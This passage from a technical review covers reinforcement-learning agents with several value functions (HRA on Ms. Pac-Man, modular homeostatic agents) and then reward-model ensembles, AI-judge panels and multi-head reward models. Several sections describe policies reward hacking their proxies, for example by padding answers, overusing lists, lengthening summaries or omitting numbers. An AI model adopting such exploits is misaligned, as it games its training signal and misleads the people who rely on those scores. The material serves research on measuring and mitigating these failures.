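One use is to answer a new question without new learning. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features, r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, such as food, water and pain. For each feature the agent learns a GVF, ψᵢ, which predicts how much of that feature will follow an action under a given policy. The value of the action is then

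Q(s, a) = w₁ψ₁(s, a) + w₂ψ₂(s, a) + …

*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) points out that the agent can evaluate the policy under any reward of this form by recomputing the sum with that reward's weights.

So far this is much the same arithmetic as the Reward Bases model, and it has the same weakness, since the stored predictions describe the agent's old behaviour. The 2016 paper partly addresses this by storing predictions for several policies. When the weights change, the agent evaluates every stored policy under the new weights and takes the action with the highest value under any of those policies, a method called *generalized policy improvement*.

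Take the rat's choice between corridor X (food worth 1 or water worth 1) and corridor Y (0.7 of each). Suppose the rat has learned one habit while hungry and another while thirsty:

| | X: food | X: water | Y: food | Y: water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry habit | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Thirsty habit | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Both habits lead the rat to X. If food and water now matter equally, X is worth 1 under either habit and Y is worth 1.4, so the rat goes to Y, where neither habit would have led it. If only water matters, X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0.7 under the thirsty habit, so the rat goes to X and turns towards the water.

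*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) states that the combined policy does at least as well in every state as the best stored policy. It may still miss a better policy that is very different from all the stored ones. The method also needs a predictor for each feature under each policy, so ten policies and twenty features need two hundred predictors. It assumes that the reward is an exact weighted sum of the features, but *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) proves performance guarantees for tasks that violate this assumption, and reports good policies on unseen tasks almost immediately.

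The recent study *Composing egocentric and allocentric maps for flexible navigation* applies the same idea to an agent that learns one set of predictions relative to its own body and another relative to the room. Its goal and obstacles moved every 1,000 episodes. After each move, the full agent relearned good routes quickly, while a version without the body-centred set was much slower and hit barriers more often. But the body-centred set also describes the surroundings in a way that stays valid when the room changes, so the benefit may have come from that description rather than from having two predictors.

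### The illusion of control

Generalized policy improvement adds up food and water under one policy at a time. Many agents with several value functions instead let each sub-agent learn by the standard *Q-learning* rule, in which the target for sub-agent k is

rₖ + γ maxₐ′ Qₖ(s′, a′)

Each sub-agent takes the maximum over its own values, so it learns what it could get if it chose every later action itself. That is why the rat's separate predictors overrated corridor X.

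The consequences can be worse than a bad choice of corridor, because the agent may never move at all. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 is in the middle of three feeders, each one step away and holding a meal worth 1. The only way on from a feeder is back through the middle. For a sub-agent rewarded only at the first feeder, going there is worth 1, staying put is worth 0.9 (it can go on the next step), and going to either other feeder is worth 0.81. The whole agent adds the sub-agents' values, so going to any feeder totals 1 + 0.81 + 0.81 = 2.62, and staying put totals 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. The agent therefore stays where it is, and it stays there for good because nothing has changed at the next step. With only two feeders it would go to one, since going would total 1.81 and staying would total 1.80.

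Further training cannot remove this overestimate, because all three sub-agents have learned their targets perfectly. The sum of their separate maxima is never less than the maximum of their sum, and the gap is largest where the sub-agents favor different actions, so the agent overrates the places where its goals conflict.

Q-decomposition fixes this by having each sub-agent learn from the action that the whole agent takes next. Staying put then loses its value, because an agent that stays never eats. However, every sub-agent's target shifts whenever another sub-agent changes the joint decision. A cruder fix is to have all the sub-agents predict what would follow from moving at random. Moving at random is poor behaviour, but because all the predictions assume it, they add up correctly by the linear identity. In the example, going to a feeder now totals 2.09 and staying totals 1.82, so the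 agent goes.

### Fruit and Ms. Pac-Man

van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, tested both the Q-learning rule and the random-behaviour rule. Their design, HRA for short, splits the reward into parts, trains one output (a *head*) on each part, and picks the action with the highest total.

The fruit experiment with HRA is the cleanest comparison in this literature. An agent on a 10 × 10 grid had to eat five fruits placed at random among ten possible locations, for a reward of 1 each. HRA and a standard deep Q-network (DQN) used the same network, with ten heads whose outputs a fixed last layer added together. DQN trained the network on the total, while HRA trained each head on the reward from its own location. Both learned from the same kind of data, produced by an agent moving at random. HRA learned clearly faster, and neither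 better exploration nor a bigger network explains this. HRA did best with the random-behaviour targets, and DQN did best with its usual ones.

HRA's gain came from training each head on a separate target. A network trained on a single total has to learn which fruit a reward came from, whereas HRA's targets already provide that information. When the researchers also removed each head's inputs about irrelevant fruits, HRA improved again, but DQN did worse with the same pruned network.

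Ms. Pac-Man produced the famous numbers:

| Player | Same start every game | Varied starts |
|---|---|---|
| HRA | 25,304 | 23,770 |
| Human | 15,693 | 15,375 |
| Best earlier agent | 6,673 | 2,251 |
| Standard agent (A3C) with HRA's maps of objects | 2,423 | 589 |

The last row shows that the object maps alone didn't help much. A3C also trained for longer than HRA, 800 million frames against about 150 million. But HRA had many other features that the standard agent lacked. Its designers gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own value, and added a penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost. Nearly 1,800 GVFs each predicted how easily Ms. Pac-Man could get to one spot in a maze, and an object's value was the prediction for its current location times the points for reaching the object. Two additional heads only made the agent explore, and without any exploration it performed very poorly. The result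 is good evidence that the whole combination works, but it doesn't show how much the separate values contributed.

The team also reports that an early version of the agent reached about 10,000 points and then got worse. A pellet was worth 10 and a ghost −1,000, and the GVFs' outputs ranged from 0 to 1. When one pellet remained, moving towards it could gain at most 10 points, so the agent avoided the move if it raised a ghost's GVF by more than 0.01. As the agent learned more about ghosts, it became less able to finish a level. The designers fixed this by rescaling the combined output of the point-scoring heads to a range of 0 to 1 and changing the ghost weight from −1,000 to −10. The individual heads had worked correctly, but the agent had added their outputs on scales that suited the start of a level and not the end.

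### Separate drives

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, studied an agent whose rewards come from its own needs, like an animal's, rather than from a game's points, as in Ms. Pac-Man. The agent moved around a grid with four resources centred in different corners. It had four internal levels that drained slowly, and it had to keep each near a target of 5 during a single life of 30,000 steps.

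One version used a single DQN with a combined reward. The other had a separate DQN for each need and chose the action with the highest summed value. Both versions had 1.09 million adjustable parameters in total and the same inputs, learning rate and discount factor. The researchers picked γ = 0.5 because it suited the single network best, which if anything gave that network an advantage.

The single network needed a long initial period of random moves to do well, while the modular agent did as well or better with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues think that pursuing one module's goal gives the other modules useful experience. When the agent goes to the food because it is hungry, the water module also learns what is there. This explanation is appealing, and it fits their experiment, in which they varied the amount of random exploration.

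Halfway through another test, they suddenly fixed the level of the fourth need at 20, far above any level either agent had met. The modular agent kept the other three needs near their targets, while the single network never clearly recovered. This test is less convincing because the two agents had different rewards. The combined drive was √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴), where each d is the shortfall or excess in one need, and the reward was the fall in that drive.

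Suppose the first three needs are each off by 1 and the fourth is on target. Fixing one of the three moves the drive from √3 to √2, for a reward of 0.32. If the fourth need is instead stuck at 20, d₄ is 15 and d₄⁴ is 50,625, so the same fix moves the drive from √50,628 to √50,627, for a reward of about 0.002. Unless the researchers took the stuck need out of the formula, the single network therefore lost nearly all its incentive to correct the others. The stuck need didn't affect the other modules' rewards, because each module's reward depends on one need alone. A single network rewarded by a plain sum of squares would also have avoided this problem.

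Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, trained a simulated four-legged animal with eight joints on a single reward. The reward was based on the squared distance of two nutrients from their ideal levels, minus small costs for posture and effort. The animal learned to walk, forage and balance the two nutrients. Depending on how its simulated body processed nutrients, it compromised between them in the ways that biologists have measured in real animals, and changing the weights on the two needs changed its long-term diet. The study didn't include a modular agent for comparison, so it shows that one reward can be enough to balance two needs, but not that one is as good as two.

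A fuller paper by Dulberg's team, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports that modular agents also coped better with changing environments and with a growing number of needs. The team attributes this to built-in exploration and more efficient representations. In the grid experiment, every module received all the inputs, so any gain in efficiency had to come from the modules learning to ignore most of them.

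### Predictions that the agent never acts on

Extra value functions can help an agent even if it doesn't use them to choose actions. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) added learning tasks to a standard A3C agent that learns from raw images. The main one was *pixel control*. They divided the image into a 20 × 20 grid and trained the network to estimate, for each of the 400 cells, how much each action would let the agent change that part of the image. They also trained it to predict the next reward, and replayed recent experience to train the main value function further. The agent, UNREAL, still chose its actions with its ordinary policy, which the additional outputs affected only through the layers they shared.

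On 13 levels of a three-dimensional maze game, the average score rose from 54% to 87% of an expert human's, and UNREAL needed about a tenth as much experience to match the original agent's best. Each addition helped alone, and together they helped more. Some of the gain came from replay, which gives the agent extra practice but adds no new prediction. A test on three levels compared the targets directly. Learning to control changes in the image worked better than predicting the changes, which worked better than reconstructing the image. Reconstruction sped up early learning but eventually left the agent worse off than having no additional task. The researchers suspect that it made the network focus on scenery. So the gain came from a richer representation and depended on which extra targets the agent learned.

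An agent can also learn separate values for many time horizons. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent built to discount hyperbolically. Ordinary exponential discounting is right for an agent with a constant, known chance of dying at each step. But if the agent doesn't know the risk, surviving for a while suggests that the risk is low, so it should discount the distant future less steeply. The paper's agent learns values for many discount factors and takes a weighted sum of them to approximate hyperbolic discounting.

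In a toy task with paths of different lengths and an unknown risk of death, the hyperbolic agent estimated the paths' values with an average squared error of 0.002 when its assumption about the risk was correct. The best single discount factor had an error of 0.566. The hyperbolic agent's error rose to 0.814 when the assumed spread of risks was half the true one, and to 0.493 when it was double. When the risks followed a different kind of distribution, its error was 0.235, only slightly lower than the 0.266 for a single factor of 0.975.

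They then added the many horizons to Rainbow, a strong Atari agent, and it improved on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games. A second agent that learned the same set of values but chose actions using a single ordinary one did about as well. Hyperbolic choice therefore had no measurable benefit, and the improvement came from the effect of learning the extra horizons on the shared network. Masset and colleagues' simulated agents did use the separate horizons to choose actions, though in much smaller worlds.

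### Choosing the signals

A designer has to decide what the predictors predict. For HRA, this meant listing the game's objects and setting their weights by trial and error. Successor features work only as well as the features the designer supplies, and *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks* (2019) argues for signals that each track a separate aspect of the world. Pixel control requires less knowledge of the game, but its designers still had to find out that it worked better than reconstruction.

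To save work, researchers can train a single network that takes the goal as an input, so that it can estimate values for goals it never practised. *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (2024) trained on 30 randomly chosen pellets in Ms. Pac-Man and accurately estimated the values for other pellets among the remaining 120. Agents can also choose their own predictions. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) describes agents that adjust the signals and horizons of their GVFs by *metagradients*, which means changing them in whatever direction improves learning on the main task.

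Richard Sutton has made this the centre of a larger proposal, OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An *option* is a policy together with a rule for when to stop, which is half of a GVF. According to MIT CSAIL's summary, the agent repeats five steps for as long as it runs. It creates a new feature, sets itself the subproblem of achieving that feature, learns to solve it, learns a model of what the solution leads to, and plans with the model. A robot might create the feature "charger in view", learn to bring it about from anywhere in the building, learn how long that takes, and use this when it plans a long errand. In a May 2026 lecture at MIT, reported by The Tech (2026), Sutton argued that the world is too complex for designers to supply such abstractions in advance, so agents have to find them while they run.

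Sutton has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. OaK is still a plan for an architecture, and Sutton described it as a vision in the title of the version he gave at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference (*The Oak Architecture*). It has not been tested in a controlled comparison like those above. The signals an OaK agent invents would also lack the names that make hand-chosen signals understandable to people.

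### How far toy worlds carry

HRA's success in Ms. Pac-Man depended on each predictor needing only a small part of the game's state. The full screen can be in something like 10⁷⁷ states, but how to reach a given spot in the maze depends only on Ms. Pac-Man's position and direction, which have about a thousand combinations. This works because one pellet doesn't affect how to reach another. If one object were a key and another a locked door, the door's predictor would also need information about the key, and with enough such links each predictor would need the full state again. Van Seijen and colleagues argue that many real tasks can be split, and that even two or three parts would help a lot. That seems right for a household robot that has to clean and keep its battery charged, but it's less clear for a task like writing a good answer, where correctness and tone depend on the same words.

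High game scores can also come from memorization. HRA reached 999,990 points, the most that the game can display, when the researchers added a head that memorized successful sequences of moves. This worked because every game began identically. Dulberg and colleagues' grid was more forgiving than nature in other ways, since resources never ran out and the agent couldn't die.

Auxiliary predictions have been tested most widely, since UNREAL also learned faster and scored higher than its baseline across 57 Atari games. But these results are the least relevant to whether keeping evaluations separate helps, because the agents choose actions with one value function or policy and use the other predictions only for training. The evidence that separate values help when choosing actions comes mainly from small simulated worlds whose designers already knew the right way to divide the reward.

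## Training experiments with ensembles of reward models

The members of a reward model ensemble all predict which answer people would prefer, whereas the heads in van Seijen and colleagues' fruit agent each predicted something different. If two members give the same answer very different scores, at least one of them must be wrong, so disagreement can serve as a warning.

Suppose a developer trains several reward models on the same human judgements, each from a different random seed. The models will give similar scores to answers like those in the training data, because the judgements constrain those scores. Their scores for unfamiliar answers will differ more, because they depend on chance differences in training. A policy trained against a single model will eventually find an unfamiliar answer that the model overrates. With several models, the developer can lower the reward wherever their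 scores disagree, which steers the policy back towards answers that the models score more reliably.

The reward can be the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple λ of the variance. The table shows three answers, each scored by three copies, with λ = 0.5:

| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and correct | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
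| Off-topic | 5.0, 1.5, 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.92 |
| Padded | 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.00 |

The average ranks the off-topic answer above the plain one because of a single inflated score, and both cautious rules reverse that order. The padded answer ranks first under every rule. If all three copies have learned to score longer answers higher, their scores agree closely, and no formula applied to those scores can distinguish padding from real quality.

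Taking the minimum also works only if the reward models score on a common scale. Training on pairs fixes only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same question, so one reward model could score every answer to that question 3 points lower than the others do and still make the same choices. It would then always supply the minimum, and the ensemble would give the same scores as that model alone. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

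### Measuring overoptimization with a gold model

Researchers need to know how good a policy's answers really are to tell whether it is exploiting its reward model, but asking people at every stage costs too much. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a *gold* reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used most of these labels to train *proxy* models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against one proxy and scored its answers with the gold model, treating those scores as the truth.

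They optimized with reinforcement learning and also with *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. To measure how far the policy had moved, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 2 and β = 0.5, quality peaks at d = 2 and is back at its starting level at d = 4, while the proxy's score keeps climbing. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. The team settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

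Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons both reduced overoptimization, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of data.

Because the gold score fell, an ensemble has to fix errors worse than independent, well-behaved noise, for example mistakes that appear only far from the training data. If a proxy's score were the gold score plus such noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy's but would never fall.

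### The first ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used the gold-model method to test ensembles. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and most of their proxies had 44 million. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges. Each ensemble had five proxies, trained on identical data with different random seeds.

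In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, all three rules improved final quality over a single proxy, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the two cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original policy. A single proxy needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered quality considerably. With noisy labels, the variance between the copies grew about 2.5-fold when the policy was trained on their average score, but only about 20% when the reward penalized variance. The variance penalty therefore kept the policy closer to answers on which the copies agreed. Four or five copies gave most of the benefit.

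These gains came from artificial labels. Eisenstein and colleagues worked mainly with human preferences and got less encouraging results. They pretrained a language model from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for every task and model size. On data like the training data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. The largest, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy on judging summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

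The team then compared ensembles of five differently pretrained reward models with ensembles of five that differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-n sampling on the summaries, a larger reward model served as the evaluator. Answers chosen by the average score of the differently pretrained models beat the original policy's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the models that differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single model. In reinforcement learning, the evaluator's scores fell during training most often with single models and least often with the differently pretrained ensembles.

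### Why pretraining made the difference

Coste and colleagues fine-tuned every copy from the same pretrained network, so all of them started with the same features. The copies differed only in the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the data. If the pretrained network represents thoroughness and length in nearly the same way, for example, every copy is likely to confuse them. A new pretraining run starts from different random values and uses a different sample of text, so its features and mistakes differ more.

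Eisenstein and colleagues found that the answers one reward model scored highest also scored highly with models that shared its pretraining, but significantly lower with models pretrained differently. The variance of an average is σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n], where n is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between them. Adding more copies raises n, but the variance can't fall below σ²ρ, a limit that different pretraining reduces by lowering ρ.

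It didn't lower it enough. The researchers found five ways in which policies still exploited the best ensembles:

- The assistant put about half of its answers into list form, against about 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries doubled in length.
- Summaries also copied much longer passages from the source.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- The same summaries left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer errors.

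Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well near the borderline between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from that borderline, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Members therefore only tend to disagree far from their training data, and a policy that is optimized hard enough finds the answers there on which they agree.

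### Cheaper copies

Pretraining five models takes far more compute than fine-tuning one model five times, but even with fine-tuned copies, every copy has to run to produce each score. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averaged the models' weights instead of their scores, so only one model has to run. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually gives a network that doesn't work, but networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model have weights similar enough to average. An AI judge preferred summaries from a policy trained on the averaged model to those from a policy trained on an individual reward model 79.4% of the time.

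Weight averaging also resists noisy labels better. In the team's simplified theory, a feature that a fraction p of the runs learn gets weight p when the scores are averaged and p² when the weights are. A feature learned by one run in five therefore gets a weight of 0.2 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. But a feature that every run learns, such as a shared preference for length, keeps its full weight either way. The method also requires the common pretraining that Eisenstein and colleagues found to limit diversity. In the experiments, quality still collapsed eventually, and averaging ten models instead of six delayed the collapse without raising the peak. The comparison with averaged scores is less informative because it used only two models, to limit computation.

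*Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) saves computation by giving one shared network several small scoring heads and taking the minimum of their scores. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights spread through the network, resisted reward hacking better than such heads. This would be expected if ensembles help because their members differ, since adapters can change the network's features, while the heads all share the same ones.

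Another option, used for best-of-n sampling in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), is a penalty meant to be small for typical answers and large for atypical ones. In principle, this could catch an error that every reward model in the ensemble shares.

### Panels of AI judges

Many developers now use a general language model as the judge instead of training a reward model. The judge grades each answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria, and the grade becomes the reward. Judges from different companies differ in pretraining, so when combined in an ensemble they might be expected to share fewer errors.

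*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models reduces reward hacking and derives how fast the benefit grows. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that averaging reduces errors that differ between evaluators, but an error they all share shifts the average without causing any disagreement among them.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges erred on the same pairs of answers. Ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21. The effective number of independent judges is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is their average error correlation, so these ten count as 3.5. Another study of judge panels gives its ratio in its title, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

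Stronger models were more accurate but less independent. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged 91 to 93% of the pairs correctly, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding more judges with this correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. Models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. A second judge that differed from the first only in the random seed of its fine-tuning added almost nothing, which agrees with the older result on reward models. A mixed panel of eleven frontier and weaker models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong models alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

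*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems, using the average verdict of four different models as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, then declined while the average verdict kept rising.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had more success by using the disagreement itself. Two judges rated each answer from 1 to 5. If their ratings differed by more than about 1.2 points, the answer received the average reward of its group, so it had no effect on training. The scores below are for medical questions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

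| Reward used in training | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| Average of both | 0.307 |
| Average of both, ignoring disputed answers | 0.347 |

A different pair of judges reached 0.364 when the more confident judge got extra weight and disputed answers were ignored. The best single judge reached 0.339.

This result is encouraging but fragile. Only one of the four thresholds the team tried with the first pair beat the plain average, and they chose it on a sample of the same medical benchmark. With a looser threshold that dropped only 2% of the answers, the score on that sample fell from 0.314 to 0.273, which looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of dropping answers. On science questions, the gain over the best single judge was not statistically significant. The rule also discards answers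 in which one judge correctly spots a danger that the other misses, whereas taking the minimum would give those answers a low score.

The length problem seen with reward models also occurred with judges. Liu and colleagues compared answer lengths after training on four of their five single judges, and answers became much longer with all four. The share of answers that reached a 4,000-character cap rose from about 4% before training to between 16% and 97% afterwards, depending on the judge.

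A stronger judge may help more than a second one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) updated the gold-model method by training a policy on one judge and checking the results with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Of the criteria that the policy newly satisfied according to its training judge, the paper counted those that the whole panel rejected. On medical questions, the rejected share grew from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. An ensemble of the two would have inherited those errors. The counts are probably too low, because they include only errors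 that the panel rejected unanimously.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) similarly monitors training by having a stronger judge from another model family regrade the answers every 20 steps, and it also warns that this judge is not ground truth. The policies in Mahmoud's and Liu's experiments had between 4 and 32 billion parameters. The evidence on training therefore comes from models much smaller than the frontier models, which were tested only on how they judge fixed pairs of answers.

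### Copies and specialists

Dopamine cells differ mostly in what they predict, so an optimistic cell and a pessimistic cell can both be right about the same gamble, and more learning doesn't close the gap between them. Enough of the right data would close the gap between two reward models, because both estimate the same reward. The lowest predictions of a distributional learner describe bad outcomes that really happen, while the lowest score in an ensemble is only the lowest estimate of that reward.

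Removing one reward model from an ensemble makes it slightly noisier, whereas Zafiri and colleagues' mice, which lacked dopamine in the tail of the striatum, lost a particular kind of learning about threats. Among the recordings, the cells studied by Eshel and colleagues were the most like an ensemble, because their responses were scaled copies of one another. They also had an ensemble's weakness, since neighbouring cells shared much of their noise.

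What corrects the predictors may matter more for robustness than how many there are. A mouse that expects water at the end of a path finds out whether there is any. The reward models in these experiments got no such correction, because they learned only from judgements collected before the policy began to change. Coste and colleagues leave open whether ensembles would help as much if developers kept retraining them on new human judgements.

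## Training experiments with multi-head reward models and rules for combining them

Disagreement between the copies in a reward model ensemble is a warning that some of them may be wrong, but the heads of a multi-head reward model can disagree and all be right, because an answer can be accurate, badly organized and far too long. Separate heads therefore give developers information that a single score leaves out. However, if a safety head scores an answer wrongly, there is usually no other safety score to compare it with.

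### Building the heads

A typical multi-head reward model is trained on human ratings on several scales. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, collected 21,362 answers and asked at least three people to rate each one from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then added one layer to a pretrained language model to turn its internal representation of a finished answer into five scores, which training moves towards the human ratings.

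Ratings carry more information than choices between pairs, because a 4 for correctness is meant to have the same meaning on every prompt. After the team discarded about half of the annotations, agreement between raters was 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness, 0.55 for verbosity, and 0.43 for coherence and complexity, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, so the five heads should not be trusted equally. Helpfulness and correctness are also near-duplicates. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.94, so either one explains almost 90% of the variance in the other.

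*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduced ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 heads built from an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers froze the original network and fitted only the layer that computes the 19 scores from its features, so the heads can share mistakes, as ensemble copies with the same pretraining do.

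In ArmoRM, a small *gating network* reads the prompt and produces 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. It learned to set them from preferences between pairs of answers. A prompt that could easily lead to dangerous advice should get a large weight on safety, and a mathematics problem should get hardly any. Because the weights change with the prompt, *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for inspecting reward models, avoids reducing the gate to one fixed mix of qualities.

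Most of ArmoRM's heads tended to give longer answers higher scores. To correct this, the team subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each score, R′ᵢ = Rᵢ − λᵢR_verbosity, and chose λᵢ so that the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity on a reference dataset. A policy in training writes answers unlike those in the reference data, so longer answers could start to get higher scores again.

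ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The model it was built from scored 83.6, and a HelpSteer2 model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. ArmoRM also learned from eight datasets of ratings, so some of its gain may come from the extra data rather than the separate heads. RewardBench tests only the combined score.

### Adding rewards that a program can check

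Developers often combine learned scores with automatic checks, which can cover an answer's structure, mathematics or code. These scores often have different scales. In one setup for training models to use software tools, a program gives 0 or 1 for format and −3 to 3 for how well the model's tool call matches the correct one.

*CONCUR* (2026) ran experiments with three models of at most 8 billion parameters. Removing the auxiliary rewards lowered the average score on writing benchmarks by 8 to 10 points but raised the overall average by 1 to 4 points. Halving the weights on these rewards changed the writing average by at most about 2 points.

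Most experiments on combining rewards use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The language model writes a group of answers to each question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's *advantage*, which sets how strongly training makes similar answers more or less likely. Since the advantage is a single number, developers have to combine the rewards by the time they have it.

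### The combining rules

The simplest rule is a weighted sum of the heads' scores, Σ wᵢRᵢ. HelpSteer2 used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, because these weights best separated good from bad answers on RewardBench. Correctness had the largest weight, yet a 70-billion-parameter model trained on this score with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, fell from 0.603 to 0.563 on a test of truthfulness. HelpSteer2 suggests that the training prompts may have contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format of that test. Another training method that used the same combined score did not cause this drop, so the weights alone can't explain it.

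Other rules respond more strongly to the lowest score. Suppose three heads give an answer 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, and some change to the answer then lifts the third score to 0.8:

| Rule | Formula | Score before | Gain from the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (R₁ + R₂ + R₃)/3 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| Minimum | min(R₁, R₂, R₃) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Soft minimum, k = 5 | −(1/k) ln[(e^(−kR₁) + e^(−kR₂) + e^(−kR₃))/3] | 0.49 | 0.31 |
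| Threshold | (R₁ + R₂)/2 if R₃ is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.80 |

*RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) uses the soft minimum, which approaches the mean as k goes to 0 and the minimum as k grows. For small k it is close to the mean minus k/2 times the variance of the answer's own scores, and even at k = 5 this approximation gives 0.49 here. The formula looks the same as the variance penalty for ensembles, but variance between heads may only mean that the answer really is better in some ways than in others.

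A *constraint* applies to the policy's average score, not to each answer. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that Ted Moskovitz and colleagues introduced in 2023. They first trained policies to maximize each reward and compared the results with a trusted evaluation to find the *proxy point*, the score beyond which true quality starts to fall. They then trained a single policy to reach all the proxy points while staying close to the original model. The usual technique, *Lagrangian relaxation*, gives each constraint a weight that rises while the average is below its target and falls once the average is above it. Their method removes the incentive to push a score beyond the range where it is reliable, but it requires a trusted evaluation because the proxy points can't be found from the reward models alone.

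For strict priority, a developer can make an easy reward count only if a harder one is satisfied. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, did this for mathematics, with 1 point for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens (word fragments):

| Answer | Plain sum | Length counts only if correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
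| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |

Under this rule any correct answer scores higher than any wrong one, but correctness doesn't have strict priority when rewards are averaged over all of a policy's answers. A policy that is right 60% of the time but always answers at too great a length earns 0.6 on average, while one that is right 50% of the time and always answers briefly earns 1.0, so training would favour the less accurate policy.

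The last rule is about scale. GRPO adds the rewards and then normalizes the total within the group. Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalizes each reward first and then adds:

A = Σ wᵢ(Rᵢ − group mean of Rᵢ)/(group standard deviation of Rᵢ)

A final step rescales these sums across the training batch, so a reward that ranges from −3 to 3 no longer dominates one that ranges from 0 to 1.

### Two ways to exploit a weak head

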